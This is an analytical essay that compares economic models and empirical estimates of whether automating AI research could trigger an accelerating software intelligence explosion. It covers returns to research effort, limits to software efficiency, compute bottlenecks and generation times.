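In the median case, nearly all of the extra speed comes from the initial jump. An r somewhat below 1 wouldn't undo that jump quickly. If r stayed at 0.7 and p at 0.3, each doubling would take 9% longer than the last, and an eightfold speed-up would take more than two years to wear off. For the first year or two, the size of the jump can therefore matter more than whether r is above or below 1, the question at the center of much of the debate. The value of r matters most for extreme outcomes, where progress keeps accelerating for many doublings.

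The AI 2027 forecast is towards the fast end of these results. It reaches a superintelligent AI researcher in eight months, a level Davidson and Houlden estimate is about six years of AI progress beyond their starting point. They put the probability of an explosion faster than the forecast's median at roughly 20%.

They tried a version in which AI help builds up gradually before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose from 17% to 32%, presumably because this version starts with a higher r and more room for improvement. Overall, they think progress over a year could easily be more than 3 times faster and might be more than 10 times faster, but they don't expect 30 times faster without a major change in how AI works.

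### How much better can software get?

Any model with r above 1 needs a limit on software, because otherwise A becomes infinite. Davidson and Houlden estimate the limit by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years, and they assume that training the first AI able to automate research takes 10^28 operations. That makes human learning about 10,000 times more efficient, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

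They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| More training data than a human lifetime allows | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Removing the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining and extending the best human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
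| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The gains multiply to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The top figure is reduced to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and human learning puts the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Computing power and software together have recently improved AI's effective compute about tenfold a year, so this distance is treated as 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

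This is the least certain input, as they acknowledge. The largest entry takes a rule about how much data language models need and applies it to the brain, whose best ratio of data to size could be completely different. The estimated limits also far exceed the gains in the historical record. They cite an estimate that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose by two orders of magnitude in three years, and they know of no gain much larger than that over any period. Even their lowest limit is four orders of magnitude beyond that.

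The way r falls matters as much as the distance to the limit. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually drop below 1, but their 17-month example holds it constant. If r instead fell steadily from 1.39 to zero, as in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress would peak at about 2 times its starting pace with a limit 6 orders of magnitude away, 5 times with a limit 11 away, and 9 times with a limit 16 away, so it would never reach the tenfold acceleration. Davidson and Houlden warn that assuming a steady decline could be wrong in either direction, since returns might collapse long before the limit or stay high until software is within a factor of ten of it.

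Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, limits both hardware and software progress. Gains in each diminish as efficiency approaches a theoretical maximum, and heat from computers limits total computing. Davidson and Houlden fix the supply of chips, so they need only a software limit. GATE covers a whole economy over a longer period in which chips improve and their supply grows, so software could reach its limit while AI continues to improve through hardware.

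### When research depends on investment

The two models also use different inputs to research. In *GATE*, money drives software progress:

growth rate of software = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here S is software efficiency and I is spending on software research. The exponent φ is easy to misread because it plays the same role as β here but stands for 1 − β in Jones's model.

In this equation, better software affects research effort only through the economy. AI automates tasks, output rises, and a planner who wants to maximise the value of present and future consumption decides how much of the extra output to spend on research. The equation leaves out the fact that a given budget buys more AI research when software improves.

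Under this law, software progress accelerates only if investment grows more than 1/r times as fast as software. With an r of 1.39 and software doubling every 4.5 months, spending would have to double in less than about six months, and each later doubling would have to be faster still. Companies can't do that for long unless the whole economy also grows extraordinarily fast. GATE is therefore more useful for studying AI's effect on the economy than for studying whether one company's research could take off within months.

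### What if AI automates only some of the tasks?

The threshold of 1 applies when AI does all software research on a fixed supply of chips. If AI instead does a share f of the tasks, research effort can be modelled as a Cobb-Douglas function, which is AI labour to the power f times human labour to the power 1 − f. With a fixed human staff, effort then rises as A^f, so progress accelerates only if f × r is above 1. This means AI has to do more than about 72% of the tasks if r is 1.39, or about 83% if r is 1.2.

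The required share is much lower if AI also works in the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. For example, better chips speed up software research, and better software speeds up chip research. The model also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. If the two kinds of feedback together outweigh diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

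*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, puts the threshold at 13% of tasks if automation is equal in every sector. The threshold depends only on labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector.

A simplified calculation shows why the number is so low. AI labour grows when higher output pays for more chips, when chips improve, and when software improves. Let it grow at rate X while human labour stays constant, and let AI do a share f of tasks everywhere. Research effort in every sector then grows at f × X. In the long run, this adds to the growth of AI labour in three ways:

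- **Software:** 1.2 × f × X, if r for software is 1.2.
- **Hardware:** 5 × f × X, since a β of 0.2 for chips means an r of 5.
- **Output:** about 1.6 × f × X. Of this, 1 comes from AI doing production tasks. The rest comes from general technology, with an r of 1/3 divided by a labour share of 0.6 to allow for the capital that follows.

The total is 7.8 × f × X. AI labour sustains its own growth if this total is at least X, so f must be at least 1/7.8, or about 13%. The paper's model is more general, but these round numbers give the same answer. If AI does all of software research and nothing else, the condition becomes r > 1 for software, which is the threshold for a single company.

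Hardware accounts for most of the total. Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in final goods production. In the simplified version the ratio is 5, the value of r for chips. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a separate 2025 essay by Davidson and colleagues, likewise gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The two hardware loops are slower to start because they depend on factories.

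According to the column, automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, and just above the 13% threshold, the equations could still take many decades to reach infinity. The paper's faster scenario, which combines full automation of software research with 5% automation elsewhere, reaches that point within six years.

All these figures are based on the assumption that more AI labour can always make up for a shortage of human labour. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, automating a fixed share of them no longer produces an explosion, because the tasks that only people can do limit output. Tadepalli derives a limit under which automating 13% of research tasks could never raise research capacity by more than 15% if one kind of work can't replace another at all (σ = 0), or by more than 32% if σ is 0.5.

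The outcome then depends on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive if this happens quickly enough. The required speed can be estimated for software research alone from the growth law. At σ = 0, research capacity doubles each time the human share of tasks halves. With an r of 1.39 and software doubling every 4.5 months, that share has to halve about every six months to keep the pace of progress steady, and faster for progress to accelerate. At σ = 0.5, it has to halve about once a year to keep the pace steady. Chan and colleagues know of no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how strongly they would hold back the rest, so the 13% threshold is better read as a result for an economy without such bottlenecks than as a forecast for the actual economy.

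## What does the evidence say about returns to research effort?

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they infer it by comparing how fast some kind of software improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Most central estimates for AI software lie between 0.8 and 2. Fully automated research would speed itself up if r were above 1, but most of the individual estimates are too uncertain to place r clearly above or below 1.

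### Dividing one growth rate by another

When software improves at a steady pace, Jones's law makes its efficiency grow at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. Dividing the yearly growth rate of efficiency, g_A, by that of effort, g_E, therefore gives r:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

If efficiency doubles every year while research effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this calculation the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure returns to research, and consider it good enough for rough estimates. Bloom and colleagues applied it to research on chips and crops.

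The method gives only the ratio of λ to β. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.5 and a λ of 0.4 with a β of 0.2 fit a steady history equally well, and they make different predictions only when effort departs from its trend. Suppose effort has long doubled every year, and then the number of researchers suddenly doubles on top of that trend. Software progress would speed up as follows:

| Time since the jump | Pace relative to trend, λ = 1, β = 0.5 | Pace relative to trend, λ = 0.4, β = 0.2 |
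|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.32 |
| 1 year | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 3 years | 1.07 | 1.12 |

In both cases, software eventually ends up four times better than it would have been. A researcher needs frequent, low-noise measurements around a large jump in effort to tell the cases apart, and hardly any field of software has such data.

Erdil and colleagues found that the data often can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean research effort has no effect on progress. They think a measure of research effort should at least pass this test before anyone uses it for predictions, but in many cases none of the available measures does. A bad measure can cause this failure. If a new law changes what counts as a patent, for example, patent counts will jump without any change in research, and a study that uses patents to measure effort will find that effort hardly matters.

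### From chess engines to language models

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Erdil and colleagues converted the gains from 2013 to 2024 into equivalent increases in computing time, and measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Progress jumped in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks, so the statistical models had to allow for sudden gains. Epoch AI summarises the result as an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts the estimate only a little more than one standard error below 1.

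For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of software progress over several years. They measured effort by the number of people publishing relevant papers. They used a Bayesian method, starting with a wide range of plausible values and narrowing it using each field's average rate. The median r was above 1 in all four fields, but not by a statistically significant margin.

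Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later applied the same method to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns by trial and error) and language models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they measured effort by the number of published papers and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the 90% intervals. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, lies wholly above 1. The other two are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71.

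The table combines the estimates of Erdil and colleagues, as Forethought lists them, with the later one for language models.

| What improved | Measure of effort | Central r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | Could be below 1 |
| Image recognition | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | Could be below 1 |
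| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.5 | Could be below 1 |
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight because its data are the best. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition, which is closer to the AI systems that might automate research. Both choices are defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether r is above 1. Language models are more relevant still, but their estimate, like the one for image recognition, rests on a single growth rate, which can't show whether the growth law fits the field.

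Forethought also made a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4. But classes vary so much that an estimate from one area of software is a poor guide to another. Nearly half of the classes hardly improved, so their r would be close to zero, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year, which would put their r above 10.

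### Whose work counts?

Counting a field's papers leaves out research from other fields that contributed to its progress. For example, language models use the transformer, a neural network design that relies on residual connections, which let information skip layers. Ho and Whitfill point out that this technique owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers would miss. But adding every vision paper would count a great deal of work that never helped language models.

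Bloom and colleagues also had trouble measuring research effort when they chose industries to study. They wanted to include the falling price of light, but it had fallen because of better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't measure all the relevant research. They left light out, along with other cases.

Estimates of r depend on which researchers are counted, because a small new field usually grows faster than the wider body of research around it. Suppose software efficiency triples every year. If one company does all the relevant research and its staff grows 2.3-fold a year, r is 1.3. If outside researchers also contribute and the combined workforce grows 1.5-fold a year, r is 2.7. Ho and Whitfill suspect that leaving out academic research makes r look too low for this reason. They also note that academic ideas may be less useful than they seem, since it is unclear whether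 those ideas will work at the scale of the leading companies' models.

Software efficiency is also hard to measure. Researchers usually estimate it as the part of AI progress that extra computing power doesn't explain, just as economists estimate the level of technology as the part of output that labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the estimate of computing power therefore causes an error in the estimate of software efficiency. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume a constant rate of software progress, although they think models trained to reason step by step may have sped it up.

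### Adding computing power to the inputs

AI researchers use large amounts of computing power for experiments, and that computing power has grown even faster than the number of researchers. Counting only people therefore overstates their contribution, because some of the progress came from the extra computing power. To address this, Ho and Whitfill tried a second approach, using estimates for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its computing power about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled.

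Ho and Whitfill combined people and computing power into one measure of research effort by weighting each by its share of research spending. The reasoning is that a company that spends its money well gets equal value from the last dollar spent on each input. If computing power makes up two thirds of spending, 1% more of it then raises research effort by about two thirds of a percent. They estimated computing power's share at 59% to 75%, based partly on OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, and used 67%.

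In continuous terms, software efficiency grew at 1.1 a year, staff at 0.85 and computing power at 1.3. The weighted growth of effort is 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. The same figures produce three values of r:

| What r measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth relative to staff growth | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Returns when staff and computing power grow together | 1.1 / 1.15 | 0.96 |
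| Returns to labour when computing power is fixed | 0.33 × 0.96 | 0.32 |

The threshold for a software intelligence explosion concerns labour on a fixed supply of chips, so the bottom row is the relevant one. Ho and Whitfill conclude that all their estimates should be divided by three, which lowers even the 1.9 for language models to about 0.6. This adjustment assumes that labour can partly replace experiments, to the extent that the spending shares suggest, but substitution could be easier or harder than that.

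Chan and colleagues also define r for labour alone and note that it should be lower than an r that counts increases in every input. But their estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 come from dividing software progress by the growth in published research during years when computing power was also rising. They acknowledge that this makes the estimates too high if the supply of chips stops growing, but they use them without a correction to calculate a tenfold acceleration in 17 months.

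Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also use spending shares in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, with estimates from several sources. On these estimates, software efficiency and computing power for experiments have tripled every year, and staff at the leading companies has roughly tripled. Since both inputs triple, research effort triples whatever their spending shares, so r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

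The precision is accidental. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of the yearly improvement in efficiency, and r changes a great deal from one to another even if the growth of effort stays the same:

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 0.83 |
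| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All software improvements | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All software improvements | 2.1 |

The inputs are uncertain too. Published figures cover companies' total staff, not just their researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues leave out this spending because it was probably small when the efficiency estimate was made in 2024, so their r of 1 describes research that people still mostly did themselves. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

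### A fitted λ of 1.40

The average λ of 1.40 in Ho and Whitfill's three fields would mean that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast. That contradicts the usual assumption that λ is at most 1 and the evidence from economics. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more research inputs at once.

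Ho and Whitfill consider an exponent λ above 1 unrealistic. They blame the limited data and hope the ratio is still reliable. Even if it is, a λ that is too high makes the 17-month estimate for a tenfold acceleration too short.

Leaving out computing power could push the estimate of λ above 1. In the OpenAI figures, combined effort grew at 1.15 a year and staff at only 0.85. If the true λ for combined effort were 1, a study that counted only staff would need a λ of about 1.35 to explain the same progress. Its r would be too high by the same proportion, at 1.3 instead of 0.96. This may not explain the results for the three fields, where the data are publication counts. Because each field has only one growth rate, the estimate of λ also depends heavily on the range of values the researchers started from.

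### Gains that grow with scale

Computing power may affect software progress in another way, because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older neural networks that transformers replaced in language models. It measured how much computing power each design needed to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error.

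At an easier target, a loss of 3.4, the LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient than the transformer. At a stricter target of 2.5, it was 29 times less efficient. The gap was about 77-fold at the amounts of computing power typical of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. This one invention therefore counts as three doublings of software efficiency, almost five, or more than six, depending on the scale of the measurement. By contrast, the choice between two common training methods, Adam and SGD, made about the same difference at every scale, as did the improvements from early to modern transformers.

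If a large part of past progress came from algorithms that suited ever larger training runs, the historical r includes gains that would shrink or disappear once computing power stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is the computing power used for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. Suppose T stays at 1,000 and A starts at 100, so capability, their product, is 100,000. Raising A tenfold raises capability tenfold, to a million. After that, better algorithms don't raise capability until T increases. A researcher studying a period when T rose quickly would not have seen this limit.

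Forethought also worries that returns to research effort could diminish faster than they did historically if the supply of chips is fixed. Each past increase in computing power may have opened up a new set of easy discoveries, because nobody had been able to try algorithms at that scale before. Without more chips, researchers would use up the easy discoveries at one scale and have no new scale to move to.

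Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Companies may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected more computing power soon, and so had little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed amount. If chips became scarce, researchers could start looking for such algorithms, as academic laboratories with small budgets already do to some extent. The past record would then understate what they could achieve on fixed hardware.

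We can't tell which of these explanations is right by comparing transformers and LSTMs, because the comparison shows what people invented while computing power was growing. Small models have improved more slowly, at 1.5-fold a year, but that rate doesn't apply directly to a software intelligence explosion, which would begin with more chips than any company had ever had. The slower progress is still a reason to lower the historical r for fixed hardware, but we can't use it to calculate by how much.

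### Cheaper versions of old abilities, or new ones?

Most estimates of software efficiency measure how much computing power it takes to match an old achievement. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, say that the computing power needed to match the initial training of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland call this measuring "down". They argue for measuring "up" instead, by estimating how much computing power the old algorithms would need to match the new models, and they use this argument to defend their r of 4, which is well above Davidson's estimates.

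Forethought agrees that new abilities matter more than lower costs. For example, OpenAI turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT by training it to hold a helpful conversation and adding a good interface. This made the model much more useful without making it cheaper to train or run. Forethought also observes that developers have generally cared more about building more capable models, such as GPT-4, than about making existing ones cheaper, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

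Like Davidson and Houlden, Forethought values new abilities by how many extra copies of the AI they would be worth. It raises its estimate of r for two reasons:

- **New abilities:** perhaps up to 2 times, because efficiency measurements on old tasks miss part of the gain. Davidson makes the same adjustment when he doubles his estimate.
- **Improvements that multiply:** perhaps up to another 2 times, because better training combines with gains made after training. These include better tools and prompts, or methods that let a model produce text faster.

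With these adjustments, Forethought's best guess for r is about 1 to 4. The factors of 2 are judgements that no measurement directly supports.

Cunningham and colleagues collect two estimates that allow a rough check on the adjustment for new abilities. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training compute has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling training efficiency does the same. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer implies that each point is worth about as much as having 16% to 35% more copies of the AI.

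Together, these numbers imply that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as having two to four times as many copies, or one to two doublings of AI labour. An r measured in training efficiency should then be multiplied by a number between 1 and 2, so Davidson's factor of 2 is at the top of the range. The check is weak because the estimates come from studies of different tasks and different generations of models. It also can't account for an ability that no number of weaker copies could replace, which is the possibility Kokotajlo and Lifland care about most.

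The LSTM experiment supports part of their argument. As the target became harder, the LSTM needed a rapidly growing multiple of the transformer's computing power, so measuring up gives larger gains than measuring down, at least for this invention. But the transformer also needed more computing power to reach the harder target. Only someone with enough compute for the larger training run would get the larger gain, and the AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that nobody can increase training compute.

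Kokotajlo and Lifland expect r to stay well above 1 even when computing power for experiments is limited. Forethought is less optimistic. Its best guess is 1–4 if hardware is growing and 0.5–2 if hardware is fixed. Within the fixed-hardware range, it would choose a value near the bottom if progress requires large experiments, and near the top if researchers can get a long way with better prompts and tools. The AI 2027 value of 4 is at the top of Forethought's range for growing hardware and twice the top of its range for fixed hardware.

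An r close to 4 is possible if every adjustment raises the estimate. Doubling the estimate of 1.9 for language models to account for new abilities gives 3.8. Dividing that by three, as Ho and Whitfill would for fixed computing power, leaves about 1.3. The same steps turn the 1.4 for image recognition into about 0.9. Fixed computing power therefore matters at least as much as new abilities for whether r is above 1, and it is a serious problem for a forecast that assumes an r of 4 and no additional chips.

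## Could experiment compute or waiting time stop the acceleration?

In the simplest version of the growth law, research effort consists only of labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^λ, even if the company has no more chips for experiments and every training run still takes three months. In reality, extra researchers may achieve little if they are waiting for experiments or for the next model.

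A shortage of experiment compute can cap the progress multiplier, however capable the AI becomes. A training run of fixed length adds calendar time that no multiplier can shorten. Even recent models often omit these limits. Tadepalli, for instance, says his 2026 model doesn't describe when a shortage of training or experiment compute would prevent an explosion.

### How well can researchers replace experiments?

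The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it applies to labour and experiment compute, rather than to different kinds of research work as it did earlier. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips. If companies respond by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. If they hardly change the mix, σ is close to zero.

A common formula with a constant σ is

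E = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experiment compute, L is labour and γ is the weight of compute. If K and L both start at 1 and γ is 0.5, effort also starts at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and ten times as much labour with the same compute raises effort to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8, while unlimited labour would raise it only to 2.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 900 times | With unlimited labour |
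|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.833 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | No limit |

The 900 is the jump in cognitive labour that Davidson and Houlden assume at full automation. If λ is 1, the numbers in the table are also progress multipliers. When σ is below 1, effort cannot exceed (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

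In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu work out when progress would keep accelerating towards infinity on a fixed supply of chips:

- **σ above 1:** r has to be above 1, as in the labour-only law.
- **σ equal to 1:** r has to be above 1/(1 − γ). If compute has a weight of two thirds, the threshold is 3.
- **σ below 1:** β has to be negative, so improvements must get easier to find as software improves.

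Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without any AI. If σ is below 1 and β is positive, effort levels off once labour is abundant. The company then behaves like a very fast team of constant size, so each doubling of software takes longer than the last.

The cap doesn't change the human-only years, which already assume a fixed supply of chips. It does change what a forecaster can divide them by. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median steps take 4, 19 and 95 human-only years, with a multiplier that rises from 5 to 2,000. If the multiplier rises as they assume until it reaches a cap and then stays there, the calendar looks like this:

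| Cap on the multiplier | σ that gives this cap when γ = 0.5 | Time from SC to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 24 years |
| 32 | 0.833 | 4.0 years |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.7 years |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.9 years |
| None | 1 or more | 0.9 years |

A cap of 1,000 barely changes the length of takeoff, but a cap of 32 makes it more than four times as long. About three quarters of that time is spent on the last step, which relies on the largest multipliers.

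The cap also depends on γ. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, γ is the share they now spend on compute, which Ho and Whitfill put at about 67% for OpenAI. With γ at 67%, a σ of 0.833 gives a cap of about 7 instead of 32, and takeoff lasts about 16 years. A modest change in the compute share therefore matters as much as a large disagreement about how research works.

### Can estimates from factories help?

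Most estimates of σ for labour and physical capital in the wider economy are below 1. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies to this argument. It calculates that the economic estimates imply caps between about 2 and 100, but argues that a cap below 10 is implausible for AI research and that anything below 30 is doubtful. Unlimited brilliant researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every part of the training process, whereas a washing machine factory would not gain comparably from more staff.

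The reply gives several other reasons for distrusting the factory numbers:

- **Range:** the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold in the settings that economists studied, whereas automation would change it by several orders of magnitude.
- **Quality:** the estimates cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones.
- **Time:** most of them measure what happens within a year or so. Over longer periods, people invent production methods that suit the inputs they have, and σ seems to move closer to 1. Fast AI researchers might manage such a reorganisation in days or weeks.

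These are good reasons not to use the manufacturing figure of 0.7 in a takeoff model, but they give less help in choosing another number. Forethought settles on a σ between about 0.83 and 1 largely by asking which caps sound plausible, so the cap is an assumption. It also says that the choice within this range makes little difference early in an explosion. But with 900 times the labour, research effort is 10 times its starting level if σ is about 0.83 and 30 times if σ is 1, which is a large difference in a forecast that covers months.

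Overall, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Two opposite answers from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff during this period, and they estimated σ from how much the companies changed their computing power per employee in response.

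With ordinary computing power as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and labour would easily replace each other, and there would be no cap.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, calculated by dividing research compute by training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is meaningless in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

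The two versions differ in whether they use the price of computing power or the price of a frontier-scale experiment. In the first, computing power fell in price and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as they would if it were replacing people. In the second, frontier training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, as they would if nothing could replace them. The answer therefore depends on whether a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest training run.

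The disagreement is about how to interpret the past. If the stock of chips stayed fixed during a takeoff, neither research compute nor the number of frontier-scale experiments would grow, so in both versions labour would rise while the other input stayed fixed.

The version that uses ordinary computing power has better data. But adding training compute to the statistical model completely changed σ, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct.

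Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The first estimate also depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. Another method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89. The paper describes this result as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and implies a cap of about 300 if γ is 0.5. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1.

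### Getting more out of the same chips

If frontier-scale experiments are the constraint, researchers could try to learn from smaller ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale is just as informative, the company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This raises the cap a thousandfold but doesn't remove it. For progress to keep accelerating, researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs.

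Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases and might find better methods, but that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier. For example, a small test would have shown that the transformer was better than older networks, but not by how much.

Experiments also need less compute as software improves. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. In the formula above, doubling both K and L doubles effort whatever σ is, so the threshold returns to r = 1 and the compute objection no longer applies.

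Whitfill and Wu's frontier version rules this out, because better algorithms improve the largest training runs just as much and leave the number of frontier-scale experiments unchanged. Forethought responds that over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell a great deal. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it apparently didn't.

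This is the best evidence against a σ near zero. It doesn't rule out a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers rose over the same years and could have made up for some of the missing experiments.

There is also some direct evidence that AI systems can do research with experiments that use little compute. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents spent two weeks trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. They could change only the training method and some settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, which used about 14,000 H200 chip-hours in total, or about 1.4 per run. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

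So agents can already run a long series of small experiments and beat people at a narrow task. But 10,000 runs produced a 2% improvement, and the contest didn't test whether the new settings would help a frontier model.

AI researchers could also choose kinds of research that need few experiments, such as improving prompts, tools and training after the main run. Forethought argues that σ probably differs between kinds of research and that AI researchers would pick whichever kind makes the best use of abundant labour. A compute bottleneck would stop an explosion only if it blocked all of them.

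Ord, however, expects an AI that only redesigns its own tools, without changing the underlying model, to run out of improvements quickly.

Companies need chips to run the AI researchers and train the next model, as well as to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power for the first two as separate possible bottlenecks. With a fixed supply of chips, a company can relieve one shortage only by worsening another or by improving its software.

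### What if each round of improvement takes time?

Under Jones's law, every improvement is useful the moment it exists. In practice, AI researchers have to finish an improvement and start using it before it can help them with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. It can be seconds for an AI that revises its own tools, months for a new model and decades for a new way of making chips.

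A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose software efficiency starts at 1, each round adds A² to A, and a round takes three months:

| Months | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 | 3.3 million |

If improvements took effect continuously, the same rule would give infinite efficiency after three months. With a fixed generation time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency stays finite at every date.

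An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would run on the faster computers they designed. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one, then half a year, and so on, all the doublings together take four years. If infinitely many rounds fit, any software growth without an upper limit produces an asymptote, even a constant gain per round.

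Shrinking doubling times are not enough to produce an asymptote. The table above has none, even though the doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about eight days in the fifth.

Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity even when there are no delays. His example is

dA/dt = k × A × log A

A grows faster than exponentially because its percentage growth rate, k × log A, rises as A rises. But that rate is also the speed at which log A increases, so log A grows exponentially. Both log A and A therefore stay finite at every date. If log A doubles every year, A goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, 100 million and 10^16 in four years.

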